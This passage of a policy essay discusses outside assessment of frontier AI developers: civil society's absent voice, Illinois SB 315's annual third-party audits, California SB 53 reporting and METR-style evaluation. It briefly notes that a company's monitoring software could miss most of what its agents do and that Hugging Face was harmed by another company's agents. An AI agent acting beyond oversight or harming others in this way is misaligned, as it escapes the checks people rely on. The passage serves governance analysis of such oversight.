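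Civil society has hardly any say in these arrangements beyond the nonprofits that do the assessing, and those nonprofits don't represent the people a serious accident would harm. None of the announced terms gives consumer groups, trade unions or victims a vote on who assesses the company, which risks come first or what counts as an acceptable result. Anthropic has been in talks with Hugging Face about Hugging Face becoming an evaluator. Hugging Face has been the victim of another company's agents, but it also has commercial interests.

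Such groups could have useful influence without access to trade secrets. They could vote on the questions an assessor must answer and on whether its report answered them. They could also help choose the assessor from a list of qualified organisations, which would give the company less power over the assessor. Companies might object that outsiders would direct assessors towards popular fears instead of serious technical risks, so it would make sense to reserve part of each assessment for subjects chosen by the technical team.

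### An annual audit in Illinois

An Illinois law, SB 315, makes some outside checking compulsory. Charnock and colleagues report that it requires large developers to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they use third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and the measures taken against them. They must also hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with these requirements.

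An auditor under SB 315 checks a company against a legal duty, whereas METR looks for dangers that the rules may not mention. A company could pass the audit even if its monitoring software missed most of what its agents did. The audit resembles Anthropic's annual review of its own procedures, except that a developer can't cancel it when the results are inconvenient. The EU's Code of Practice is closer to METR's work because it requires outside tests of the models, subject to its two exemptions.

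The developer still hires the auditor under SB 315, so the conflict of interest that undermined the old Gujarat audits could recur. Embedded assessors could give auditors evidence of what happens inside the company between annual visits. They may also be useful in California, where SB 53 requires developers to send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months.

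Annual audits could also make it harder for developers to abandon promises about assessors. Altman made his pledge in public, but OpenAI's assessors cannot enforce it. If a developer promised assessors employee-like access in the framework that Illinois requires, and the law bound the developer to follow that framework, the auditor could check whether assessors had received that access.
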